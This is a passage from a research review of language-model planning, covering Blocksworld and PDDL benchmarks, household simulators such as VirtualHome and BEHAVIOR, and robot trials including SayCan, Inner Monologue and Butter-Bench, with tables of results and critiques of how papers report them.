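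A checker guarantees that any plan it accepts is valid, but the model may never propose a valid one. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) has the model criticise its own plans instead. This removes the need for a checker, but also the guarantee. The paper's main Blocksworld problems had only three to five blocks.

### What newer models can do

Language models can now solve planning puzzles of this kind. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares them with conventional planners on 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban, elevators and deliveries. Each model received the full PDDL description, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked the answer. The conventional planners had 30 minutes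 per task.

| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional, competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

When the puzzles used random names, DeepSeek-R1 solved two-fifths fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, which might have helped. But it never recognised four of the domains, and it solved only seven fewer tasks across those four. Memory of well-known puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success.

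The results differ greatly between domains. Gemini solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, compared with 29 for Scorpion Maidu, and all 45 in a domain about collecting spanners. It solved only 15 Sokoban tasks, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 22, and 16 tasks in a domain about coordinating planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The conventional planners also use far less computation, and typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core.

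*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) overstates this progress by crediting language models with solving Blocksworld tasks of up to 477 blocks, with plans of up to 1,194 steps. Neither figure is a language model's result, because in the study the paper cites, 477 is the number of blocks in the largest test task and 1,194 is the length of the longest Blocksworld plan that LAMA found. Language models can still produce very long plans, such as the valid 1,729-step plan GPT-5 found for an elevator problem.

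### Finding the shortest plan

In their own experiment, Bohnet and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Pro's plans were as short as possible. Short plans matter more for a robot than for a puzzle, since every unnecessary action takes time and could fail. The researchers gave the model the rules, one solved example and a shuffled list of facts such as "b7 is on b4". The model had to work out from this list how the blocks were stacked, then plan how to dig out certain blocks and build a new tower from them.

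In most of their puzzles, each goal block starts in a different tower and the bottom block of the new tower stays on the table. If $d(b)$ blocks are on top of goal block $b$ and there are $n$ goal blocks, the shortest plan has length

$$C_{\text{opt}} = \sum_b 2\,d(b) + 2(n-1)$$

Each block in the way takes two actions to unstack and put down. Every goal block except the bottom one also takes two, to pick up and stack. One of the puzzles has 50 blocks, but the goal is only to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks are on top of b3 and three are on top of b16, so the shortest plan has $2 \times 10 + 2 = 22$ actions.

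| Puzzles | Number | Solved by Gemini 3 Pro | Solved with the shortest plan | Solved by LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taller towers, more towers and more goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| More towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Taller towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| More towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

(The text of the paper gives a success rate of about 58% for the second and fourth rows, but its detailed results support only 33% and 36%.)

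Gemini solved about a third of the puzzles, more than twice as many as LAMA. But LAMA had only 60 seconds per puzzle, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a conventional planner could do with more time. The puzzles also suit a simple strategy of clearing the right towers and then building the new one, because the towers don't affect one another.

The last row does not fit that pattern. When a tower contains two goal blocks, the shortest plan moves some of them straight onto the new tower during clearing, but Gemini often put them on the table first. On a puzzle with eight towers, Gemini used 110 actions, while LAMA found the shortest plan, which takes 84. On larger puzzles LAMA was less efficient than Gemini, and LAMA solved none with more than 20 towers.

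Rewriting the first three sets of puzzles as abstract graphs, with no mention of blocks or stacking, made little difference. Gemini solved 41 of those 124 puzzles as graphs and 43 as blocks. This is consistent with the small drop in its score with random names.

For the puzzles it solved, Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens (words or word fragments) per action in the shortest plan. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model simulates the plan step by step. Its failures tended to come near the top of its token range, and some were abrupt. For one puzzle that needed 1,614 actions, it returned a plan with 16. A planner that works this way may fail with little warning when a task is too long.

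### What still causes failure

Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on a very simple version of Sokoban. Each puzzle is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box in between, so the solution is to repeat the same move the right number of times. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long and appeared in four orientations. The models had a limit of 32,768 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together.

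Accuracy fell steadily once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. Monti and colleagues attribute the drop to counting errors. If the model miscounts with probability $p$ at each square, it gets a corridor of length $\ell$ right with probability about $(1-p)^\ell$. With a 3% chance of error per square, the probability is 47% for 25 squares and 5% for 100. The formula doesn't fit the results perfectly, since GPT-5-mini did unexpectedly well at around 50 squares. On long corridors, the models often repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

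Monti and colleagues suggest this is a fundamental limit on planning ahead. That seems too strong, given that GPT-5 produced a plan of 1,729 steps. The corridor puzzle mostly tests whether a model can count identical characters in a drawing made of text, whereas PDDL lists every object by name.

More important for robots, giving GPT-5-mini a conventional planner as a tool improved accuracy only modestly. The model only had to describe the corridor in PDDL, using rules that people had written and verified, and the tool would find the plan. Syntax errors occurred just seven times in 320 runs. In most failures, the tool solved the problem it was given, but the model had described a corridor of the wrong length.

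In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness on ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark that splits planning into eight kinds of question. These include finding the first invalid action in a plan, working out the effects of an action, and naming an action that can never become possible. The researchers gave 1,040 questions to open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters and initial reasoning limits of 8,192 to 32,768 tokens.

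They then borrowed a method from educational testing to ask how many separate abilities the pattern of right and wrong answers implies. The best balance of accuracy and simplicity came from a model with two:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Each $\theta$ is a language model's level of one ability, and each $b$ is how much of it the question requires. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the terms are 0.95 and 0.10, the chance of a correct answer is below 10%.

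Huang and colleagues call the first ability *operational reasoning*, which is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second is *structural enumeration*, which is working out what could ever happen from the current state. Larger models and chain-of-thought improved operational reasoning but not structural enumeration. The evidence that these are separate abilities is moderate, since a statistical model with two abilities predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for a model with one.

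In one delivery problem, a model had to name an action that could never become possible. It named a flight between two airports, which was possible immediately. A correct answer was to unload the aeroplane somewhere without an airport. The model applied the rule that flights need airports but misidentified which places were airports.

In another experiment, Qwen3.5-27B had to name a fact that can never become true, or state that there is none. It was right 57% of the time with chain-of-thought and 70% when the researchers gave it a complete list of reachable facts. A partial list reduced accuracy to 37%, perhaps because the model treated whatever was missing as impossible. When the model wrote its own program to generate the list, accuracy was 35%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. On a similar task about actions that can never become possible, the complete list raised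 accuracy only from 7% to 10%, so the lack of a list can't fully explain the model's errors.

Huang and colleagues didn't test the best proprietary models, which are stronger than any of these. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may already be better at structural enumeration, but a score for complete plans doesn't show this directly, because a model can often find one valid plan without working out everything that is possible.

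Debnath and colleagues separated the difficulty of a problem from the difficulty of its vocabulary. They took 40 Blocksworld problems with short solutions and replaced more and more of the names with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B, limited to 2,048 tokens, had the following success rates:

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
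| 100% | 40.0% |

The shortest plans were the same length throughout, so only the wording can explain the overall drop. But the drop was 11 problems out of 40, and in another test in the same paper, Qwen 2.5-72B did slightly better on a separate set of renamed problems (35%) than on ordinary ones (30%). Qwen is also an older model with a small reasoning budget. Its large loss and Gemini's small one fit the view that longer reasoning can make up for some of the help that familiar words provide.

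Difficulty that comes from the problem itself is easier to predict. Debnath and colleagues estimated it with an old shortcut that ignores everything an action makes false, so a block stays uncovered once it has been uncovered. The estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan. A system could use them to send problems with short plans to a language model and those with long plans to a conventional planner, but it would also have to account for how well the model handles the vocabulary.

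### From blocks to bodies

Many of the constraints in these puzzles also apply to a robot clearing a table. It has to move whatever is on top first, and it can't pick up anything else when its hand is full. The results suggest that a strong language model can now order such steps correctly, given a complete description of the situation. Most household tasks need far fewer steps than the puzzles Gemini failed to solve.

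Puzzles differ from robot tasks mainly in that a puzzle lists every block and every relevant fact, while a robot has to work them out from its cameras. GPT-5-mini got the length of a corridor wrong even though the whole corridor was in its prompt as text. A checker also depends on an accurate description. It can reject a plan to pick up a glass while the hand holds a plate, but it will approve the plan if the description wrongly lists the hand as empty.

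Actions in a puzzle are also exact. "Pick up A" always works, regardless of where the hand grips the block or whether the arm can reach it. A real gripper can drop the block or knock over the tower, so a plan that VAL would accept may fail at its first step. Simulated homes bring back some of these problems, mainly by hiding objects and limiting what the planner can see.

Finally, Blocksworld doesn't change while the model generates a plan. At 47 tokens per action, a 20-action plan would take about 940 tokens, or nine seconds at 100 tokens per second. A robot can usually wait that long before it starts, but not while a glass is sliding off a tray. Moving a body also requires planning with time and numerical quantities, which Corrêa and colleagues left for future work.

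Chain-of-thought results from puzzles may also not carry over to vision-language-action models, where reasoning helps only if it changes the movements that follow. In a puzzle, the model's answer is the plan, so better reasoning can improve the score directly.

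## Planning tests in simulated households

A simulated household resembles a robot's working conditions more closely than Blocksworld does. Requests are ordinary, such as "make breakfast", and objects may be in cupboards or other rooms. The planner also has to express each step as an action the simulator can perform, which was the main obstacle in early tests.

### Turning free text into permitted actions

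In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 and Codex (a related model trained on code) on 88 everyday tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome. VirtualHome accepts only short commands such as "open fridge". Combining its 42 kinds of action with the objects they can apply to gives 47,522 commands. The prompt contained one example of a task and its plan. The models had no further training and no view of the home.

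People judged GPT-3's plans correct 78% of the time, compared with 70% for plans that other people had written in VirtualHome's restricted vocabulary. But VirtualHome could run only 8% of GPT-3's plans. "Microwave the chocolate milk" uses a verb the simulator lacks, and "open TV" should be "switch on TV". A plan could also fail because it skipped a step, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

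The remedy was to replace each phrase with the permitted command closest to it in meaning. At each step, the planner proposes several phrases $\hat a$. A second language model $f$ turns phrases and commands into vectors, and the system selects the command $a$ with the highest value of

$$\max_{\hat a}\left[\,C\big(f(\hat a), f(a)\big) + \beta\,P(\hat a)\,\right]$$

$C$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, $P$ is the average log-probability the planner gave the phrase, and $\beta$ is the weight on $P$. The selected command replaces the original phrase in the prompt, so the planner bases its next step on the command the simulator will run. The system also picks a relevant example for the prompt, such as the plan for "Shave" when the request is "Apply lotion", and stops when no command is close enough.

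| Planner | Could run, free text | Could run, matched | Judged correct, free text | Judged correct, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 18.1% | 78.6% | 64.9% | 54.9% |
| GPT-3 | 7.8% | 73.1% | 77.9% | 66.1% |

Far more plans ran because every step was now a valid VirtualHome command, but some steps lost their meaning in the conversion. For example, no single command covers the several actions in "Brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste". Other plans ended too early, partly because VirtualHome had no command for something the task needed. Correctness dropped by 10 and 12 points, but the exact size of the drops is uncertain because each score has a standard error of 5 to 8 points.

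A plan can run and still be useless. Plans from the small model GPT-2 ran 39% of the time, mostly because the model repeated the example from the prompt instead of addressing the request.

### Where household plans go wrong

A success rate doesn't show which part of the planning failed. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore divided planning into four parts and tested 18 language models on each part separately, using existing data or tools for the other three. The table illustrates the four parts with a request to clean a fridge and gives scores on 100 tasks from BEHAVIOR, a simulator whose tasks need 14.6 steps on average.

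| Part | What the model writes | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the goal | The final condition: the fridge is not stained | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Dividing it into subgoals | The cloth is soaked, then held, then the agent is next to the fridge, then the fridge is clean | 49.0 | 60.0 |
| Ordering actions | The commands that achieve the goal | 47.0 | 81.0 |
| Predicting effects | The preconditions and effects of each action | 67.0 | 89.0 |

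The first score is an F1 score, which penalises both missing and unnecessary conditions. The others are success rates. For the last part, a conventional planner has to find a plan using the model's action definitions.

o1-preview did much worse on subgoals than on actions, even though subgoals leave out detail. The model still has to work out which intermediate states are reachable and describe them precisely.

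Many mistakes in interpreting the goal come from how people talk. For "serve a meal", every model put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate, because people say "put the chicken on the table". Models also mistook intermediate steps for part of the goal. GPT-4o included an open freezer in the final conditions for having a drink, so a robot following that goal literally would leave the freezer open.

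When a plan stops partway, it is usually because a precondition was not met. For example, a character who is sitting has to stand up before doing most other things, and models often left out that step. Li, Zhao and colleagues classified the errors in the action plans in more detail. The percentages below are again for BEHAVIOR, and the examples of wrong order, impossible use and invention are made up for illustration.

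| Error | Example | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Takes something from a closed box without opening it | 36% | 6% |
| Wrong order | Wipes the fridge, then soaks the cloth | 9% | 0% |
| Impossible use of an object | Tries to open a plate | 1% | 2% |
| Unnecessary step | Opens a box twice | 0% | 3% |
| Invented object or action | Fetches a sponge in a home that has none | 1% | 0% |

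GPT-4o's most common error by far was omitting steps, which o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, mostly avoided. On VirtualHome, however, o1-preview had a lower success rate than GPT-4o (65.2% against 71.5%), and 11.5% of its action plans contained an invented object or action, compared with 2.0% of GPT-4o's.

Recent papers that use this benchmark mostly test methods for improving a planner. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) raised one small model's success at ordering actions on VirtualHome from 14% to 33%, but a stronger model improved only from about 32% to about 36%. *ReCAPA* (2026) reports 77% on BEHAVIOR and calls this better than o1-preview, although Li, Zhao and colleagues measured o1-preview at 81%.

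### Planning from images

All of these planners received either a description of the home in words or no description. In *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), vision-language models had to act on what a simulated camera showed. The benchmark has 1,128 tasks in four environments. In two of them the model chooses whole skills, and in the other two it must specify small movements. Planning is closed-loop, since the model gets feedback and makes a new plan when an action fails.

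| Environment | What the planner outputs | Best score | GPT-4o | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | Skills such as "find an apple" | 64.0% | 56.3% | 58.0% |
| EB-Habitat | Skills, with navigation only to places that hold objects | 68.0% | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| EB-Navigation | Short moves, turns and camera tilts | 57.7% | 57.7% | 17.4% |
| EB-Manipulation | Seven numbers for the position, rotation and grip of a robot arm | 28.9% | 28.9% | 16.2% |

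Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best scores in the first two environments and GPT-4o in the other two. The gap between household tasks and manipulation comes partly from what counts as one action. "Pick up the apple" is a single command in EB-ALFRED, whereas in EB-Manipulation the planner has to work out where to put the gripper and how to turn it. To help, the prompt includes the estimated positions of objects, and the image has boxes drawn around them. Without the boxes, GPT-4o's score on the basic manipulation tasks fell from 39.6% to 27.1%.

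Removing the images made almost no difference to GPT-4o's scores on the household tasks. In EB-ALFRED, the "find" skill does the searching, the prompt lists the valid actions, and the simulator gives text feedback on whether an action failed and why. Removing that feedback lowered GPT-4o's score on the basic tasks by ten points. A planner can do well on EB-ALFRED without seeing anything, so a high score is weak evidence of grounding.

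Images can still matter for a planner trained to depend on them. *RoboAgent* (2026) moved a planner from ALFRED to EB-Habitat and found that the main obstacle was visual, because EB-Habitat looks less realistic and contains many types of objects that ALFRED lacks.

Yang and colleagues also examined 110 of GPT-4o's failures. Perception errors caused only 4% of the failures in EB-ALFRED, but 33% in EB-Manipulation. In EB-ALFRED, missing steps accounted for 23%, invalid actions for 22%, and wrongly treating the task as finished for 13%. Long tasks were harder than basic ones. In EB-Habitat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 96% of the basic tasks but 58% of the long ones.

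### Results with 2026 models

EmbodiedBench's leaderboard is a poor guide to the best current models because its 2026 challenge excludes commercial models and open models with 10 billion parameters or more. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It gave ten vision-language models the same tasks from 32 existing benchmarks and one new one, with little supporting software so that the models made the decisions. For seven of the ten models, the table shows how many tasks each solved in a single attempt. ALFWorld is closely related to ALFRED, and HumanCLAW is the test described earlier in which a simulated body has to find an object and sometimes sit on it.

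| Model | ALFRED and ALFWorld (40 tasks) | VirtualHome (21) | HumanCLAW (13) | Manipulation (182) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 | 20 | 2 | 44.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29 | 20 | 3 | 41.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 | 20 | 1 | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 | 12 | 2 | 20.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 4 | 12 | 2 | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 4 | 11 | 0 | 11.0% |

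(The text of the paper gives a range of 4 to 8 out of 40 for the three open-weight models at the bottom, but its detailed results support only 4 to 5.)

GPT-3's plans could rarely be executed in VirtualHome, but the best models now solve nearly all of its tasks, at least in this version, which describes the home in symbols. The models differ much more on tasks that depend on images. The two best solved about three-quarters of the ALFRED and ALFWorld tasks, and the others each solved less than a third.

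These scores can't be compared directly with the ones from 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 3 of the 20 ALFRED tasks, or 15%, while the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on EB-ALFRED. Claude models have surely not got worse at household tasks. The newer test allows only eight rounds of interaction and has a different interface, and 20 tasks is a small sample.

Supporting software also affects the results. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* concludes that many isolated benchmarks come close to saturation when the model is given well-designed supporting software, examples in the prompt, and a large enough budget. Remaining problems include long tasks, recovery from failure, and transfer between tasks.

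Some of the errors from 2024 persist in subtler forms. In one ALFRED task, DeepSeek's model washed a bar of soap and put it in the object called "Bathtub", when the goal required "BathtubBasin". It stopped with one of three conditions met. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then corrected it by moving the soap. All ten models failed all eight sitting tasks. GPT-6 Astra came within 20 centimetres of the target and issued the "sit" command in five of them, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in seven. The records don't show which condition was unmet, so the planner may have positioned the body wrongly or the simulator may have mishandled the command. But on one couch task, Gemini 4 Argon declared that it was seated and stopped too early, as Yang and colleagues saw GPT-4o do.

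Low-level control has improved a good deal. The best manipulation score in EmbodiedBench was 28.9%, and three models now exceed 40% on the mixed set above, although the tasks and tools differ. Opus 5.5 leads on that set because it does well on one source that supplies 50 of the 182 tasks. If all 13 sources count equally, Gemini 4 comes first. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where models control a simulated robot by writing code, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 37 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 15. Astra solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but only 15 on all three attempts, and for a household robot, solving a task every time probably matters more.

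*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) introduces a narrower test, with less encouraging results, that asks whether a step in a plan can be carried out and what it would change. On the multiple-choice half, Seed2.1 Pro scored 39.7% and the very large open model Kimi K2.5 scored 33.5%. A planner can apparently produce many workable plans without reliably answering questions about their steps, though I'd want to see GPT-6 Astra's score before concluding much.

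Other successors make the tasks broader or longer. *UniETP* (2026) uses one set of observations and actions across four household simulators, which should make it easier to tell a good planner from one that has adapted to a particular simulator. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) replaces predefined goals with long requests in a user's own words.

### What the simulators leave out

Most of these tests share two simplifications with Blocksworld: an action always works if its preconditions hold, and the world doesn't change while the model plans. Embodied Agent Interface gives each action a single fixed outcome, and Huang, Abbeel and colleagues assume that some low-level controller can carry out a step such as "grab cup". A correct plan therefore counts as a success even if a real hand would often miss the cup.

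These tests also mostly leave out balance. The body in HumanCLAW can't fall over, and VirtualHome doesn't penalize a plan that involves carrying a full pot across a wet floor.

Simulators that model contact between objects restore some of the missing physical difficulty. In one manipulation task in the comparison by Huang, Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek's model brought the gripper to within 2.8 millimetres of its requested position above a ball. In four later checks, the gripper still wasn't holding the ball, which had shifted. This problem couldn't have arisen in a household benchmark with a "pick up" command.

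Researchers have used the BEHAVIOR simulator both ways, and the results show how much difference this can make. With actions that always work, o1-preview's plans achieved the goal in 81% of tasks. In the annual BEHAVIOR challenge, which has 50 long household tasks, the robot must make every movement with two simulated arms. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the 2025 winner, which scored 26% even though the challenge gives partial credit for each subgoal (BEHAVIOR, *Challenge Leaderboard*). The gap between the two results doesn't reflect execution errors alone, because the tasks were different and the winner was a VLA with no separate language-model planner. None of the ten models in the 2026 comparison completed any of its five BEHAVIOR tasks.

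Even correct steps may not fit together. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes work by Rui and colleagues in which an agent chained together skills learned by π0.5, a successor to π0. Completing one skill did not always leave the robot in a position to begin the next. For instance, a robot might put a pan down successfully but with the handle against the wall, where its gripper can't reach. A planner given only the information that the pan is on the counter would have no basis for predicting the problem.

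## Robot trials of prompted planners, with and without feedback

A robot may miss its grasp, or someone may move the cup it is going to fetch. A planner can respond to such events only if it receives feedback about them. Two Google systems from 2022, SayCan and Inner Monologue, show how much difference feedback makes on real robots. Their language models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because Inner Monologue reused SayCan's kitchen, tasks and scoring method and mainly added feedback. Both planners are *prompted*, meaning that a general-purpose language model gets instructions and worked examples as text and has no extra training for the robot.

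### Choosing a step the robot can carry out

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, to a one-armed robot on wheels in an office kitchen. SayCan has a library of short skills, such as "find a sponge" and "go to the table". Before every step, it scores each skill $\pi$ and runs the one with the highest value of

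$$p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\;\, p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

PaLM supplies $p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$, the probability that the skill's description $\ell_\pi$ is the right next line of a plan for the request $i$. A *value function* supplies $p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$, the probability that the skill will succeed from the current state $s$. It is a separate network, trained on successful and failed attempts, that estimates this probability from the robot's camera image. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that a failed skill makes no progress.

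The website for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows a case in which PaLM prefers "pick up the sponge" when that isn't yet possible. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | PaLM's score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

SayCan runs "find a sponge", adds it to the plan and scores every skill again. With a sponge now in view, the two scores for picking it up might rise to 0.70 and 0.80, giving a product of 0.56. SayCan repeats this process until "done" has the highest score. PaLM only scores skills from the library, so it can't suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have.

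Ahn and colleagues tested 101 requests and measured planning and execution separately. Planning counted as successful if at least two of three people judged that the chosen skills could fulfil the request, and execution if at least two of three judged from video that the robot had fulfilled it.

| Version | Valid plan | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen where the skills were trained | 84% | 74% |
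| SayCan, real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| FLAN, a smaller language model, mock kitchen | 70% | 61% |
| PaLM's text matched to the nearest skill | 74% | not tested |
| PaLM's scores without value functions | 67% | not tested |

The planning success rate was 3 percentage points lower in the real kitchen than in the mock kitchen, and the execution success rate was 14 points lower. If the robot completed tasks only when the plan was valid, it carried out about 88% of its valid plans in the mock kitchen and 74% in the real one. The gap between planning and execution was widest for drawers. In a separate test of 21 requests, every plan was valid, but the robot completed 33% of the tasks.

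The value functions helped most when the right plan depended on the starting state, such as whether the robot was already holding the can. On 11 requests of this kind, they raised the share of valid plans from 18% to 64%. Even with the value functions, PaLM tended to end long plans too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the value functions.

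SayCan uses a new image before choosing each skill, but PaLM gets no feedback on whether the last one worked. If the gripper misses a can, the plan still lists "pick up the coke can" as if it had succeeded. The value functions might then give the next skill a low score, but they have no way to pass the reason to PaLM.

### Writing the results into the prompt

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, addressed this by adding text to the planner's prompt as the robot worked. They used three kinds of feedback:

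- **Success detection:** a line such as "success: no" after a failed skill.
- **Scene description:** a list of the objects in view, or of the subgoals achieved so far.
- **Human answers:** replies to questions from the planner, such as which drink the person would prefer.

One example in the prompt shows the intended behaviour. The robot tries to pick up some water, but the scene description lists only tea, grapefruit soda and chips, so the next step is to pick up the soda.

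The kitchen trials compared SayCan with two versions of Inner Monologue on eight requests. In some trials, people deliberately made a skill fail, so the robot had to try again or choose a different skill.

| Tasks | SayCan | Success reports | Success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Fetching and throwing away | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
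| Picking up objects, disturbed | 12.5% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Fetching and throwing away, disturbed | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All trials | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

SayCan almost always failed under disturbance. With success reports, the planner could repeat a skill, and object lists seem to have helped it choose a different one, at least on the fetching tasks. The 120 trials cover 18 combinations of system, task and condition, so the percentages are based on about seven trials each, on average. The individual figures are therefore rough, but feedback didn't lower the score in any row.

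The 60.4% figure is also somewhat inflated, because a person supplied the object lists. When Huang, Xia and colleagues tried two automatic detectors on ten kitchen episodes, the more accurate one missed 28% of the objects.

In trials on a tabletop, a planner controlling a real robot arm received automatic feedback. The arm stacked blocks or sorted fruit from bottles, while researchers added random errors to its movements. It succeeded in 20% of trials when the planner got a list of objects only at the start. Updating the list raised this to 45%, and reporting whether actions had succeeded, without updating the list, raised it to 40%. With both kinds of feedback, the arm succeeded in 90% of trials. The combination works well because each kind fixes a different problem. An updated list includes objects that were hidden at the start, and a report that a grasp failed prompts another attempt.

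Feedback helped much less when the executor was the main problem, because telling the planner that a tower has fallen doesn't make the arm steadier. In a simulated version with random errors in the arm's movements, perfectly accurate feedback raised the success rate for stacking all the blocks from 4% to only 26%.

### Wrong feedback and ignored feedback

A success detector can miss failures as well as raise false alarms. When it misses a failure, the planner continues from a false description of the world. To guard against this, the kitchen system used two networks that compared images from before and after the skill. One estimated whether the skill had worked, and the other predicted which skill the robot had performed. The system reported success only if both outputs matched the intended skill.

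The planner can also fail when the feedback is correct. In some trials, it chose skills for objects that weren't on the object list it was given.

A wrong goal is even harder to catch. In the simulated tabletop trials, the language model first wrote its own list of subgoals, and the feedback reported which of them the robot had achieved. If the model had misread the request, the feedback would have shown progress towards the wrong arrangement. A person can intervene, and in one demonstration the planner switched tasks correctly when someone changed the request midway. But the published success rates don't cover human answers, so the benefit of those answers is unknown.

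Retrying may also be useless when an earlier choice has made a later step impossible. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compares Text2Motion, which never revises its sequence of skills, with planners that choose one step at a time and can retry a failed skill. On the difficult tasks, being able to replan brought no measurable benefit. Text2Motion predicts how each action will affect later ones, which may matter more than retrying in cases like the pan left with its handle against the wall.

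### Passing the butter

In the kitchen trials, a failure could come from the planner or from the arm. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) largely removed arm failures by using a robot with no arms. The robot is a small wheeled base with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. Existing software handles mapping and obstacle avoidance, while the language model chooses actions such as driving to a point on the map, taking a photo or sending a message.

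Six models attempted each task five times. Three people did the same tasks by remote control with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the building's layout beforehand.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
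| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, at 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. People averaged 95%. Each model had 30 trials, so Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude differ by only one trial. Gemini ER 1.5, the robotics-trained model that serves as the planner in Gemini Robotics 1.5, scored 27%, so its robotics training brought no visible benefit here.

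Sharrock and colleagues sorted the failures into five kinds: using the tools wrongly, misreading the map, misunderstanding the social situation, misinterpreting images, and making small movements poorly. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and returned to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. Claude correctly suspected which bag held the butter, but lost track of its own position while turning for a better look and gave up.

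The system took a picture every second while the robot was moving and supplied a new map after each movement, so most of these failures didn't come from a lack of feedback. No model detected that the recipient had gone. Inner Monologue's object lists might have stated that the person was missing, but this feedback didn't, so the model had to identify the empty chair as relevant.

Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% success rate on the route with short moves to luck. Models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, through walls, and the failed attempts sometimes moved the robot around the corner by accident.

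These models are all more than a year old. Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, estimate that robot policies have improved about ten times faster since June 2026 than before. That estimate is for manipulation, but it is a good reason not to treat Butter-Bench's scores as current.

In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Anthropic returned to a 2025 experiment in which its employees programmed a robot dog with or without help from Claude. This time Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone. The dog failed to fetch the ball, but according to the company's summary, quoted in Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026), the model was about 20 times faster than the previous year's best human team, which had help from Opus 4.1.

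### Keeping a written record

Feedback about the last step isn't always enough. A radio looks much the same before and after someone presses its button, so a robot that uses only the current image may skip the button or press it twice. Xu, Li and Ye (2026), in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a planner to keep notes on its progress. Unlike the planners above, it learned from recorded robot demonstrations.

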